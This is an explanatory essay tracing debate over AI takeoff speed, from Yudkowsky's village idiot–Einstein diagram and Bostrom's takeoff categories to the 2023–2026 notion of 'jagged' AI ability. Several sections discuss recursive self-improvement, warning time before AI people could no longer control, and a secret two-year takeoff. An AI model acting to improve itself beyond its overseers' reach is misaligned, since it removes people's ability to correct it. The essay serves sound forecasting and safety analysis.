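# How language models changed opinion on whether AI would "start high" or progress unevenly

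## The narrow human band and its first critics, 2008–2018

Writers on AI risk have long disagreed about how machines will surpass people. AI might improve slowly, matching the least able people at intellectual work first, then average people, and the most gifted only decades later. Or it might stay below nearly everyone until late and then overtake everyone in a very short time, in almost every field at once. Between 2008 and 2014, some of the most influential writers expected something close to the sudden version, and one simple drawing did much to make it seem obvious.

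Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI about as capable as people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all fields. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, although authors differ on where it begins. The human range is the span of ability on a task from the least to the most capable people. How long AI stays in that range affects warning time, which is the time between clear signs that very powerful AI is near and the arrival of AI that people could no longer control if it turned against them. If AI stays in the human range for decades, people can study and correct it while some humans are still smarter than it is, but they can't if it crosses the range in a week.

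### The village idiot and Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and one of the founders of AI safety research, published the drawing in May 2008 in *My Childhood Role Model*, after using it in lectures. One line shows intelligence as people meet it in daily life, with the "village idiot" at the left end and Einstein at the right. A second, longer line starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, puts the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side a little further on, and then continues to the right with nothing marked on it. Yudkowsky put the two men close together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. He argued that their genetic differences amount to "engine tweaks", whereas a chimpanzee's brain differs from theirs in design.

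The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had seen the drawing at the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, and told Yudkowsky that "Einstein should be way off on the right". Yudkowsky, who had admired Hofstadter since childhood, put the disagreement down to a cultural gap. What belonged on the far right was a computer the size of a planet, an idea he had met in science fiction at the age of twelve. (He conceded that arguing from fiction is a fallacy.)

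That reply addresses how far the line extends beyond Einstein, but it does less to settle how far apart the two men are. The distance depends on what the line measures, and nobody had a unit for it. The two men are close together on a scale of abilities that nearly everyone has, such as learning a language as a small child or guessing what a neighbour wants, but far apart on a scale of new physics produced per lifetime.

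### Three claims in one drawing

Readers drew three claims from the diagram: that the space of possible minds above humans is vast, that human brains are nearly alike in design, and that AI will cross the human range fast. Yudkowsky's essay argues for the first two, which together make up the narrow-band claim that the human range is tiny compared with the distance from animals to humans and from humans to possible machines. The essay doesn't forecast speed, but readers easily inferred a forecast from it. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), the blogger Scott Alexander recalled finding the argument "really convincing" and described what it seemed to imply. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimpanzee in 2030, then for all anyone knew it might reach an ordinary person's level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's on 2 January.

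A vast space above humans doesn't imply that AI will cross the human range quickly. Suppose the human range makes up one hundredth of the distance from a mouse to the best possible mind. At a steady pace, AI would cross it in six months if the whole journey took fifty years, but in fifty years if the whole journey took five thousand. Extending the scale further above humans makes the human range look smaller on a diagram, but doesn't shorten the time needed to cross it.

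The similarity of human brains comes closer to supporting a fast crossing, but only if the work needed to improve an AI from one level to another is roughly proportional to the difference in brain design between creatures at those levels. Evolution offers some support for this. In the debate with Robin Hanson described below, Yudkowsky pointed out that natural selection, which works through small changes and without insight, got from apes to humans, with brains three times the size expected for a primate of their weight, in about five million years and with no visible slowdown.

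There are good reasons to doubt that evidence. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, an essay that counts the village-idiot point among the strongest arguments for a sudden takeoff, warns against taking evolutionary dates at face value, because for most of those millions of years selection was improving traits other than intelligence. The essay acknowledges that small changes to a brain can have huge effects on behaviour, but it still predicts that the step from human-level AI to AI much smarter than all of humanity would take at least years, because the absolute improvement would be immense and hardware would limit it.

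### The speeds that people stated

Yudkowsky did forecast a fast takeoff, but on other grounds. In late 2008 he debated the question with Hanson, an economist who expected many AI systems to improve together and trade skills, as firms do. In his 1 December post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky predicted a jump in the ability of a single AI on "a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

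Yudkowsky attributed this jump to feedback, which he compared to interest on a bond. An investor who spends the interest every year collects money at a constant rate, so the total after time t is m·t. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, the rate of return depends on the total so far, and the total grows as e raised to the power m·t. In general, feedback turns an equation y = f(t) into dy/dt = f(y). Human researchers improving AI resemble the investor who spends the interest, since their own brains stay the same however good the AI gets. An AI that redesigns itself reinvests its gains, because it is improving the system that does the designing. Yudkowsky did not think anyone could solve such equations for a real AI. He argued only that the process would either fizzle out or explode, because a pace that humans could comfortably follow would require returns to diminish at exactly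 the right rate.

The Center on Long-Term Risk questioned the comparison. Human developers far smarter than today's AI are working to improve it, and it is usually easier to improve something much less intelligent than oneself than something equally intelligent. An AI at the human level would not have this advantage. The constants also matter, since slow exponential growth can lag behind steady human progress for a long time.

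Two days after the "weeks or hours" post, Yudkowsky listed what his analysis permitted and ruled out. Programmers might push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability, though he thought this unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree. They should not be able to keep pushing it smoothly to the level of a very smart human and then slightly beyond without an explosion. He also doubted that an AI could show human-like skill in one field alone. He argued that doing biology research as a person does draws on a whole mind, and that a machine with only that ability would be like a world economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. He concluded that "you can't count on warning, or time to react."

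Later that month, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if takeoff lasted two years rather than "weeks or hours". Hanson answered that if people could see the AI after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secret for two years was difficult but hardly unheard-of. A much later summary, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, puts Yudkowsky's range at a few hours to a few years, depending on the starting point. It contrasts his view with that of the researcher Paul Christiano, who expected a more gradual takeoff.

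The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the diagram to a much larger audience in chapter 4 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He measured takeoff from human-level AI to radical superintelligence. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 6* summarises his categories: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In Bostrom's model, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it ("optimization power") divided by how hard it is to improve ("recalcitrance"). He expected the effort to rise once AI neared the human level, first because success would attract money and researchers, and later because the AI would do much of the work itself. Recalcitrance might fall at the same time. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but that nobody could rule out a slow one.

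Bostrom used the diagram only to explain why people might misjudge progress. An observer who lumps every system below the human level together as stupid will miss a long, steady climb and then see a sudden leap. The leader of the reading group noted that even if people could mistake easy progress for hard progress, that gives no reason to think progress will be easy. The leader also doubted Bostrom's suggestion that a new human-level AI might leap ahead by reading the whole internet, and asked why its developers would not already have had it read most of the internet on the way to that level, as developers of language models later did.

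Alexander gave the clearest picture of how a narrow band would affect warning time. In his *Superintelligence FAQ*, published in September 2016, he imagined computers that start at the level of a rat in 2020 and gain two points a year on an invented scale of intelligence. He applied that rate to two versions of the scale. One spreads humans widely, while the other spaces creatures by how much evolutionary work separates them, which puts humans close together.

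| Level that AI reaches | Wide human range: score and year | Narrow human range: score and year |
|---|---|---|
| Rat | 10, in 2020 | 30, in 2020 |
| Chimpanzee | 30, in 2035 | 60, in 2035 |
| Village idiot | 60, in 2050 | 90, in 2050 |
| Average human | 100, in 2070 | 98, in 2054 |
| Einstein | 200, in 2120 | 100, in 2055 |
| As far above Einstein as Einstein is above the village idiot | 340, in 2190 | 110, in 2060 |

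(At two points a year the chimpanzee level on the wide scale should come in 2030, so the later dates in that column run five years late. Nothing in the argument hangs on it.)

If the human range is wide, people have fifty years between the first AI of average human ability and the first to match Einstein, and can spend them testing and retraining machines no more capable than humans. They have only one year if the range is narrow, and superintelligence follows five years after that. Until 2050, someone living through either history could not tell which one it was. Alexander called the narrow version a "moderate" takeoff and reserved "fast" for a crossing in days or weeks.

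Since the computers gain two points a year in both columns, the whole difference comes from where Alexander placed the marks. The argument again depends on the missing premise that AI research moves at a steady speed along a scale whose spacing was set by evolution. If going from 90 to 100 is as hard for engineers as going from 30 to 90, the crossing takes thirty years instead of five.

### What the games showed

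Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, reported in the project's *The range of human intelligence* that in the games with records, programs had taken decades to get from weak human play to the best human play.

Chess has the best record. Its Elo ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to about 2800 for the world champion. Programs took roughly forty years to go from 1300 to 2800, which is three quarters of that range, so the full crossing took longer. In Go, programs needed around 25 years to cover most of the distance between beginners and top professionals. A checkers program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, and about forty years later, in 1994, the program Chinook beat the second-highest-rated player in history, although Grace knew nothing of the progress in between. On the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, IBM's Watson took only two or three years to go from the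 lower end of champion level to beating the best player, but this covers just the top of the human range. Grace guessed that the whole range would have taken at least a decade.

She also found wide gaps between people. A 1957 study of laboratories found that the most productive researchers often achieved at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one sitting of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. These people had all chosen their field and were presumably better at it than most, so the spread across the whole population must be larger.

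How much this proves is debatable. Grace acknowledged that most of the cases are board games and that general intelligence might behave differently. No chess program redesigned itself, so the record cannot refute a forecast that rests on self-improvement. But it does undermine the inference from the diagram alone. Chess masters and beginners have nearly identical brains, yet programmers needed decades to take chess programs from beginner to master level.

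Go had served as evidence for the other side. In the FAQ, Alexander noted that as late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and that in March 2016 AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. His account is accurate, but so is the more gradual one, since anyone who followed the ratings of Go programs had decades of notice, even though AlphaGo still made a large final jump. Someone who waited for a professional to lose had six months.

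### Harmful mutations and four ways to reconcile the data

Grace still had to explain how such similar brains could perform so differently, and she drew her answer from genetics. Every generation brings new mutations, and most of those that have any effect are harmful. Natural selection removes the harmful ones only gradually, so a population always carries some slightly damaging mutations. How many it carries depends on how fast they arise, how much harm each one does and how strongly selection acts against them. If some of these mutations impair thinking, people will differ in intelligence whether the brain's basic design is easy or almost impossible to improve.

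Breaking a random part of a machine will often make it worse, but an engineer can't learn from this how hard the machine was to design or how to improve it. Grace gave the extreme example of brain-dead patients. Their brains often have much the same architecture as anyone else's, yet nobody would infer that an AI at the level of a dead human is nearly at the level of a living one. Similarity of design is therefore a poor guide to the effort AI developers face. Grace's own side can't use a wide spread of human ability to show that AI will be slow either, and she said that one could conclude little about its pace from human variation. The timings from games are better evidence because they measure machine progress directly.

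Alexander changed his mind about part of this in 2017. He found Grace's data "overall very convincing" but still found Yudkowsky's argument persuasive, so he considered four ways to reconcile them.

Mutations could explain why people vary, but he was not satisfied, because the difference between a mouse and an average person still seemed immeasurably greater than the difference between that person and Einstein. He next considered that human brains did not evolve to play chess. A brain that solves hard physical problems to catch a ball may play chess only through some clumsy emulation, like a child who can use a powerful gaming computer only to build a calculator out of *Minecraft* blocks. The human range in chess might then reach almost to the lowest possible level of play. Driving counted against this explanation. It uses abilities that brains did evolve for, seeing objects and moving among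 them, yet self-driving cars seemed to have stalled between the worst human drivers and the best.

Self-driving cars already beat people at judging distances, reaction time and not getting lost, but they still couldn't handle ice on the road or an animal running out. This suggested another possibility, that AI spends little time at any general human level. It might be far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others, with an average that happens to fall within the human range. Alexander thought this was "no doubt true", but found it surprising that the average fell there so often.

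Alexander was left with the idea that the diagram itself was wrong. If a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200, then most of the scale below Einstein lies inside the human range, and AI that progresses steadily will spend most of its time there. As a rough check, he compared brain sizes, which ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in a sample of 46 men and from 275 to 500 in chimpanzees. The men's brains therefore differed by up to 450 cubic centimetres, fairly close to the 550 separating the smallest of them from the largest chimpanzee brain. Brain size is a very weak proxy for intelligence, as Alexander acknowledged. He also found a wide human range only partly reassuring, because it would mean that evolution had raised intelligence enormously in a short time. If so, developers who reach some critical level might be able to raise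 it further just by adding hardware.

### Starting high and uneven skills

A slow crossing reassures people only if AI enters the human range near the bottom. In 2018, AI Impacts considered the possibility that it would not. Its review, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, examined arguments for expecting a sudden jump and defined a large jump as a single advance worth more than about ten years of earlier progress. Such jumps are rare in the history of technology, so anyone who predicts one for AGI has to explain why AGI is special.

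The argument it called "starting high" begins with an exception to that record. The first example of anything is a jump from zero to one. The first roller coaster raised the number of roller coasters from zero to one, and raised the most joy that any roller coaster had caused from zero to some positive amount. New inventions can also begin at a high value on some measures. The first aeroplane was about forty feet wide, and no series of tiny aeroplanes came before it. AGI might do the same on measures that matter to society. It would be the first of a very new class of thing, and its mature form would be extraordinarily powerful. Some people also held that a half-working version would be useless, so the first version to work would already work well.

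AI Impacts thought this unlikely. If a new technology starts high on something important, some broader and older measure should jump too. For instance, an AGI that could transform the economy on arrival would suddenly increase the ability to turn resources into profit, which people have been improving by other means for centuries. The measures on which technologies do start high, such as the width of aeroplanes, tend to be ones nobody cares about. Humans show that weaker general intelligences can function, which is evidence against the idea that AGI must work superbly or not at all. AI Impacts relied heavily on the historical record and said that a single counterexample could weaken its argument, as could evidence that very valuable technologies tend to begin with large jumps.

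AI Impacts treated "uneven skills" as a separate argument. A machine can replace a person at a task only if it has a minimum level of every ability the task requires. Its abilities will reach that minimum at different times, and by the time the weakest does, the rest will be well past it. For example, by the time a self-driving car is safe enough to go anywhere, it may be far better than any human at noticing bicycles, so cyclists' safety would jump when such cars became common. Likewise, the first AGI to meet the human minimum on every skill should be far above it on most.

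AI Impacts countered that one kind of process replaces another all the time, yet large jumps are rare. People also seldom have to hand over an entire task. Drivers have used computers to navigate for years, so self-driving cars will bring no leap in navigation. But AI Impacts admitted that such sharing has limits, because a human driver can't use the quick reactions of a computer that steers badly.

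Uneven progress and a high start are therefore compatible. Suppose a job takes ten skills, and AI improves at each of them smoothly but at different speeds. It can do the job alone only when its slowest skill reaches the human minimum, and by then the other nine may have been superhuman for years. Measured by what it can do unaided, AI starts high. If people can supply the missing skill in the meantime, as with navigation, partial systems come into use early and the world sees weaker versions first. Otherwise, the first usable machine may be far better than a person at most of the job, even though no single skill improved suddenly.

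## How uneven ability became the usual description of AI, 2023–2026

Language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce text of their own, entered office work without a clear division between the computer's part of the job and the user's. One chat window offered drafts, summaries, calculations and strategic advice, all equally fluent, and users had to find out for themselves which to trust. A 2023 experiment measured how well skilled people did this, and the paper about it introduced the word "jagged" to describe AI. An AI system is jagged if its strengths and weaknesses are uneven compared with a human's.

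### The consultants' experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2026; working paper September 2023) describes a trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which hires about 1% of applicants. Each consultant first did a task without AI, to set a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and training material on how to write prompts.

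About half of them (385) worked through 18 steps to develop a shoe for a neglected market, including brainstorming, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. Pretests had shown that GPT-4 could do such work well from simple instructions. The other 373 had to tell the chief executive of an imaginary company which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet that looked complete, and notes from interviews with company insiders that included details that changed the answer. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong unless a person guided it.

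| Average result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe project: quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe project: share of steps completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe project: minutes to reach the last step | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: correct recommendations | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: coherence of the argument, from 1 to 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe project, AI raised quality by 30% for consultants without the training and 34% for those with it, and consultants who had done worse at the baseline task gained most. On the brand case, AI users were right less often than those without AI, by an average of 19 percentage points. The training seems to have made this worse, although the difference between the two AI groups is statistically weak. Graders who did not know the right answer found the AI users' recommendations more persuasive, even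 when the recommendations were wrong.

The researchers deliberately included only one task outside GPT-4's competence, so the results can't show how common such tasks are in consulting. The results also describe people using AI rather than AI alone. Consultants could have ignored GPT-4 on the brand case and presumably done as well as the group without it. But the trial does show that capable people, working in their own field, could not reliably tell when a task was beyond the AI. This complicates the hope that humans will supply whatever skill a machine lacks, because they first have to notice that it is missing.

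### How the word spread

On 25 July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI with a large online following, posted about "Jagged Intelligence", which he called "the word I came up with" for models that solve complex mathematical problems but get wrong whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the paper on the consultants' experiment, replied three minutes later with a link to it. Karpathy answered that he might have come across the paper. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces this exchange and concludes that the paper probably inspired Karpathy's term.

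The meaning had shifted slightly. The consultants' "frontier" separated tasks on which AI helps people from tasks on which it harms their work, whereas Karpathy was comparing the machine's own abilities with a person's. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, quotes him as writing that human abilities are "highly correlated and improve linearly all together, from birth to adulthood". If that is roughly right, it explains why a single line from the village idiot to Einstein seemed natural. People who are good at one intellectual task tend to be good at others, so one number captures a fair amount about them, but this may not be true of a machine.

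Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, spoke in 2025 of "artificial jagged intelligence", and by April 2026 people building AI used the term widely, according to Metz in the *New York Times*. AI systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. A few months later, a software engineer in Sri Lanka who needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away asked several leading chatbots whether to walk or drive, and they told him to walk.

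The way companies train these systems partly explains their uneven ability. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts thousands of problems, a program checks each answer, and training strengthens the methods that led to correct ones. This works well for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, and less well for philosophy or creative writing. In a review of 2025 that the developer Willison (2025) excerpted, Karpathy called training against such automatic checks the main new stage in building language models. He expected abilities to "spike" near whatever a program can check. On this account, jaggedness comes partly from the choice of training tasks.

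### Putting a number on it

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed a way to measure all this. The team works at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Their method starts from the average human score on each task and the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread around that average. A model's raw result x becomes

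z = (x − human average) / human standard deviation,

so that a z of 2 means two standard deviations above the average person. To stop one extreme result from swamping the rest, the method clips z at a limit such as 3 in either direction. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped values:

J = √[ (1/N) · Σ (z − average z)² ],

where N is the number of tasks. A model that is equally far ahead of people at everything, or equally far behind, has a J of zero. A low J therefore indicates evenness and not human-level ability.

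Their worked example compares two of Google's models on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: score | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| Mathematics: z | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| Visual reasoning: score | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | 75% |
| Visual reasoning: z | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
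| Average z | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| J | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z values. That is about 1.50 for the older model (half of 3.01) and 0.91 for the newer one (half of 1.82). Gemini became better overall, and its performance became more even because it improved far more at the puzzles than at mathematics.

Morris and colleagues offered these figures only to illustrate the method, and they are not evidence of a trend. If the profile contained nine mathematics tests with the same result and one set of puzzles, the older model's J would be 0.90, practically the same as the newer model's in the original example, although the model itself had not changed. The two human averages also come from different groups. Only students who do well in earlier rounds may sit the AIME, so a comparison with ordinary adults would put both models much further ahead in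 mathematics. The AIME also has just fifteen questions, and a perfect paper earns a z of 2.50. Gemini 3 Pro's mathematics score therefore had almost no room to rise, while its puzzle score could still rise a good deal.

Clipping can hide a growing lead in the same way. A model that was 3 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and exactly average at visual puzzles would have a J of 1.5. If its successor were 10 above in mathematics and 1 above at the puzzles, the gap would triple from 3 to 9, but clipping would reduce the 10 to 3, and J would fall to 1.0. Morris and colleagues concede that the ceiling is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human standard, such as the top 0.1% of people. That would make the ceiling easier to interpret but would hide just as much above it, which matters in a field like mathematics, where AI solved famous open problems in 2026.

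### Strange intelligence

The choice of tasks affects the index so much because no neutral list exists. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) use this to argue against ranking minds on any single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are vastly many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to weigh them. One formula may score a system's general intelligence at 3.56, and another, about equally plausible, will give a very different result. Humans look like the model of general intelligence partly because humans chose the tests, which don't count abilities people lack, such as sensing electric fields in water.

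They call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles human intelligence, and they call AI "strange" because it combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who described chatbots as "savant systems" and warned that anyone who expects AI to behave just like a person before superintelligence arrives might be caught off guard. So neither the advice to walk to the repair shop nor a high score on an IQ test shows whether a system has general ability.

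If they are right, the village idiot–Einstein diagram is wrong to place intelligence on a single line at all, which is a more basic fault than misplacing the marks. The growth equations of Yudkowsky and Bostrom would share this fault, because they treat intelligence as one quantity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that without a linear ordering, intelligence can't grow exponentially. A defender of the equations could fairly reply that they might describe something narrower, such as the speed at which AI systems improve AI systems, and that a forecast of sudden takeoff needs only that.

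Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as brains and AI systems work differently. This is a separate, weaker claim. A machine that beat every person at every task would rank higher however the tasks were weighted, so the lack of a single scale doesn't rule out such a machine. A different design doesn't guarantee a human advantage either. A pocket calculator works nothing like a brain, and no one beats it at long multiplication. The prediction is more plausible if it rests on the number of possible tasks. There are so many that people will probably stay better at a few, though those few may not be important.

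### Disagreement about the future

People widely agree that AI is jagged now. This is based on what prominent figures have written, not on a survey. Developers and critics use the word, and so do people with opposite expectations of the next few years. They disagree about the future, partly because staying jagged can mean two things. AI could remain far better at some tasks than at others while beating humans at all of them, or it could remain worse than humans at some.

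*The Shape of AI*, Mollick's December 2025 essay in One Useful Thing, considers whether all of AI's skills will eventually exceed the human level. The writer Tomas Pueyo had argued that they will, even the relatively weak ones, because human ability is mostly fixed while AI's grows fast. Mollick thought that some might not. Language models did not permanently learn from new tasks, and this might prove harder to fix than AI companies expected. Small gaps can also prevent AI from doing a whole job alone. In one project, GPT-4.1 took two days to reproduce and update twelve systematic reviews of medical research, which would traditionally take one person about twelve years. But the process still needed a human because GPT-4.1 could not email researchers to ask for unpublished data. Mollick expected sudden advances whenever a company removed such an obstacle, much as the "uneven skills" argument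 of 2018 implied.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, gave the fullest case for lasting jaggedness in a talk in October 2025. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, offers four reasons:

- **Checking.** Training works best where success is easy to verify. Nobody has a quick test for a business strategy, or for a good plan for a child's summer camps.
- **Context.** A programmer can paste a whole body of code into a model. A colleague of Toner's who manages grants relies on awkward university portals, out-of-date guidance and knowing whom to ring, which nobody can paste anywhere.
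- **Adversaries.** A scientist's AI has no one trying to trick it, but a military system or a service open to the public does.
- **Physical work.** Even jobs that people can mostly do by video call often draw on years of handling things. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts for his experiments, finds that they don't quite work, and builds others.

Some of these reasons are likely to hold longer than others. Companies can reduce the problem of context by giving AI systems access to portals, email and records. The problem of adversaries may last longer, since attackers get better AI too. The difficulty of checking is the most fundamental problem, because it limits the method that has recently improved models most.

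Toner set this case against three ways of expecting jaggedness to disappear. One was based on a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. On its single rising line, GPT-2 is a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary schooler and GPT-4 a smart high schooler, and the line continues to an automated AI researcher. The chart resembles the long line of 2008, with school years in place of animals, and has the same weakness, because no school year describes a model with such uneven abilities. Toner noted that models of late 2024 got about half of a set of PhD-level science questions right but struggled to say whether two drawn lines crossed once or twice.

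Another was the "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could take over a remote employee's job without any change to the workplace. Toner accepts that something like it may arrive, but suspects that uneven systems will have transformed much else by then. The third was automated research, the idea that once AI can do AI research, it can work out how to fix whatever it is still bad at. Toner accepts that people who expect this may be right, and that AI may in the long run surpass humans at most or all things. She disagrees with them mainly about the order in which abilities will arrive and the time between them. Morris and colleagues similarly expect jaggedness to last, but allow that it may be a passing phase that would end once a sufficiently advanced AI taught itself the abilities it lacked.

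Experience so far doesn't decide between these views. By spring 2026 many weaknesses people had pointed out in 2024 were gone, and the economist Alex Imas told Metz that "the valleys in the technology are closing". But companies work on the failures they hear about, so famous examples would disappear even if models had become no better at unfamiliar tasks. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the underlying problem is fundamental, and *Jagged Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes his remark that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". New kinds of task are a better test than old failures. In March 2026 the researcher François Chollet released ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles without instructions. Untrained people could solve all of them and the leading AI systems mastered none, though that result describes only the models of that spring.

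The argument from automated research depends on whether AI can do research that a program can't grade. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the prospect of AI automating AI research seriously enough to test it. In their first trials, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. If open-ended research is one of AI's weak areas, AI can't use it to improve the others until developers have found another way to improve that one.

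But much of AI research can be checked. Programmers can measure whether code runs and whether a model trains faster, and Morris and colleagues note that systems strong in coding could remove a major bottleneck in research even if the systems' own ideas remained limited. Automation could therefore speed up the field well before an agent writes a paper that reviewers accept. The rejections also show only that a gap existed. Showing that it was growing would require the same test on several generations of models, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat theirs regularly.

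## What the village idiot–Einstein dispute settled, 2023–2026

A jagged AI has no obvious place on the village idiot–Einstein diagram. Readers of LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI risk that Yudkowsky founded, nevertheless spent more than two years trying to place GPT-4 and its successors on it, because their positions seemed to show whether he had been right about the human range.

### Measuring people first

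Around the time of GPT-4's release in March 2023, one contributor suspected that the diagram made the range of human ability far too narrow. In mathematics, programming, fiction and chess, the typical practitioner seemed much closer to a beginner than to the best in the world. Most people could contribute nothing to general relativity or to any of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. Another reader called these last examples circular. Such problems are famous because only the most able humans can make progress on them, so most people would fail at them however narrow the human range was.

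Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, replied with measurements that favour Yudkowsky. In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler compared the best and worst of every thousand people at abilities with a natural unit, including running. The best often managed only two to three times as much as the worst. Machines can go far outside that range. Most people can repeat four or five digits backwards, while a computer can store trillions.

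Gwern had no theory of why the factor was so small, but he suggested how it could fit with enormous differences in achievement. Publishing research takes intelligence, ideas and hard work, and a person's output may depend on the product of such abilities. If there are five of them and each varies by a factor of 2.5, someone at the top of all five will publish about a hundred times as much as someone at the bottom of all five, since 2.5⁵ ≈ 98. An AI that improved at all these abilities together would quickly cross even this wide range of human achievement, but one that improved unevenly would be held back by a single weak ability.

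Chess ratings show how much the relative size of two gaps in ability depends on the unit. In rough figures from the same discussion, a player making random moves rates about 0, a typical casual player 1000 and the world's best nearly 3000. In rating points, the gap between the casual player and the best is about twice the gap between the random player and the casual one. But every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so the lower gap multiplies them by about 300 (10^2.5) and the upper gap by about 100,000 (10^5). Measured in odds, the upper gap is therefore about 300 times as large as the lower one.

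A reader also found a 1960s experiment that counted how many trials people and animals needed to learn to pick the odd object out of a set. Monkeys took 1,470 trials, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best humans 138. The reader concluded that the best and worst humans were about as far apart (622 trials) as the worst humans and monkeys (710). However, the "worst humans" were young children, so part of the gap between humans only reflects age.

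### GPT-4 and the one-year deadline

In April 2023 another reader derived a forecast from the diagram. The reader assumed that GPT-2, from 2019, was roughly at the level of a chimpanzee and that GPT-4 was past the village idiot, a step that had taken four years. If the step from the village idiot to Einstein was much smaller, Einstein-level AI should follow within about a year. The reader thought this very unlikely, doubted that Yudkowsky still believed it, and asked whether he had ever acknowledged the mistake.

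Some people disputed where GPT-4 stood, replying that any village idiot can navigate a complicated place while controlling a body and GPT-4 could not. The questioner answered that this was like calling a dolphin stupid because it can't climb trees, and that nobody who talked to both would think the village idiot smarter.

The most useful reply drew on the history of chess programs, which were superhuman at short tactical tricks long before they could beat the best players. A program's results depend mostly on its strengths while it is far below the human level, and on its weaknesses once it is near or above that level. An uneven AI will therefore seem to slow down as it enters the human range, even if each of its abilities keeps improving at the same rate. Chimpanzees and humans probably share many mental weaknesses because their brains are built alike, so the short time evolution took to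 produce the gap between them is a poor guide to how fast machines with different weaknesses will improve. It also follows that an AI would cross the human range faster if its mind were more like ours.

Yudkowsky had already conceded something similar in a podcast interview, saying that GPT-4 was "hanging out for longer in a weird, near-human space" than he had pictured. He had found it easier to imagine the endpoint, where an AI has all the capabilities, than a stage where it has only some.

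A forum post, *Measuring artificial intelligence on human benchmarks is naive*, claimed instead that GPT-4 was arguably already well past human intelligence. In its first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and every word counts equally. People test whether the model can name the country in a sentence about a rainy day in Nairobi, because they care about that word, but the model gains just as much from guessing that "capital" follows "the". GPT-2 was already better than people at predicting the next word. The post compared GPT-4 to a novelist who tries only to write better stories and comes to rival top scientists as a by-product. It added that if AI becomes dangerous at some objective level of intelligence near the human one, everyone's survival so far should count as evidence against the danger.

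The point about tests is fair, but predicting words is an odd basis for comparison, since people hardly ever practise it. The post also concedes that it has no principled measure of generality. Without one, it shows only that GPT-4 predicted words better than people do, which gives little reason to think it had reached the level of planning that worries people.

### The concession of 2025

In 2025 an X user wrote that the diagram's tiny gap had turned out to be "completely wrong". Yudkowsky agreed that he had "underestimated this distance", at least partly out of "youthful idealism", but added that his peers had clearly bet against him and he had won. The delay was also less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, OpenAI models from 2024.

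Seven per cent of 75 years is about five years, far longer than the days or weeks that many readers had expected. The percentage makes it look shorter than it is, because for most of those 75 years the field had few researchers and weak computers. The remark about GPT-4o and o1 is a better defence. If AI reached the bottom of the human range only in 2024, nobody could yet know in 2025 how long it would take to reach the top.

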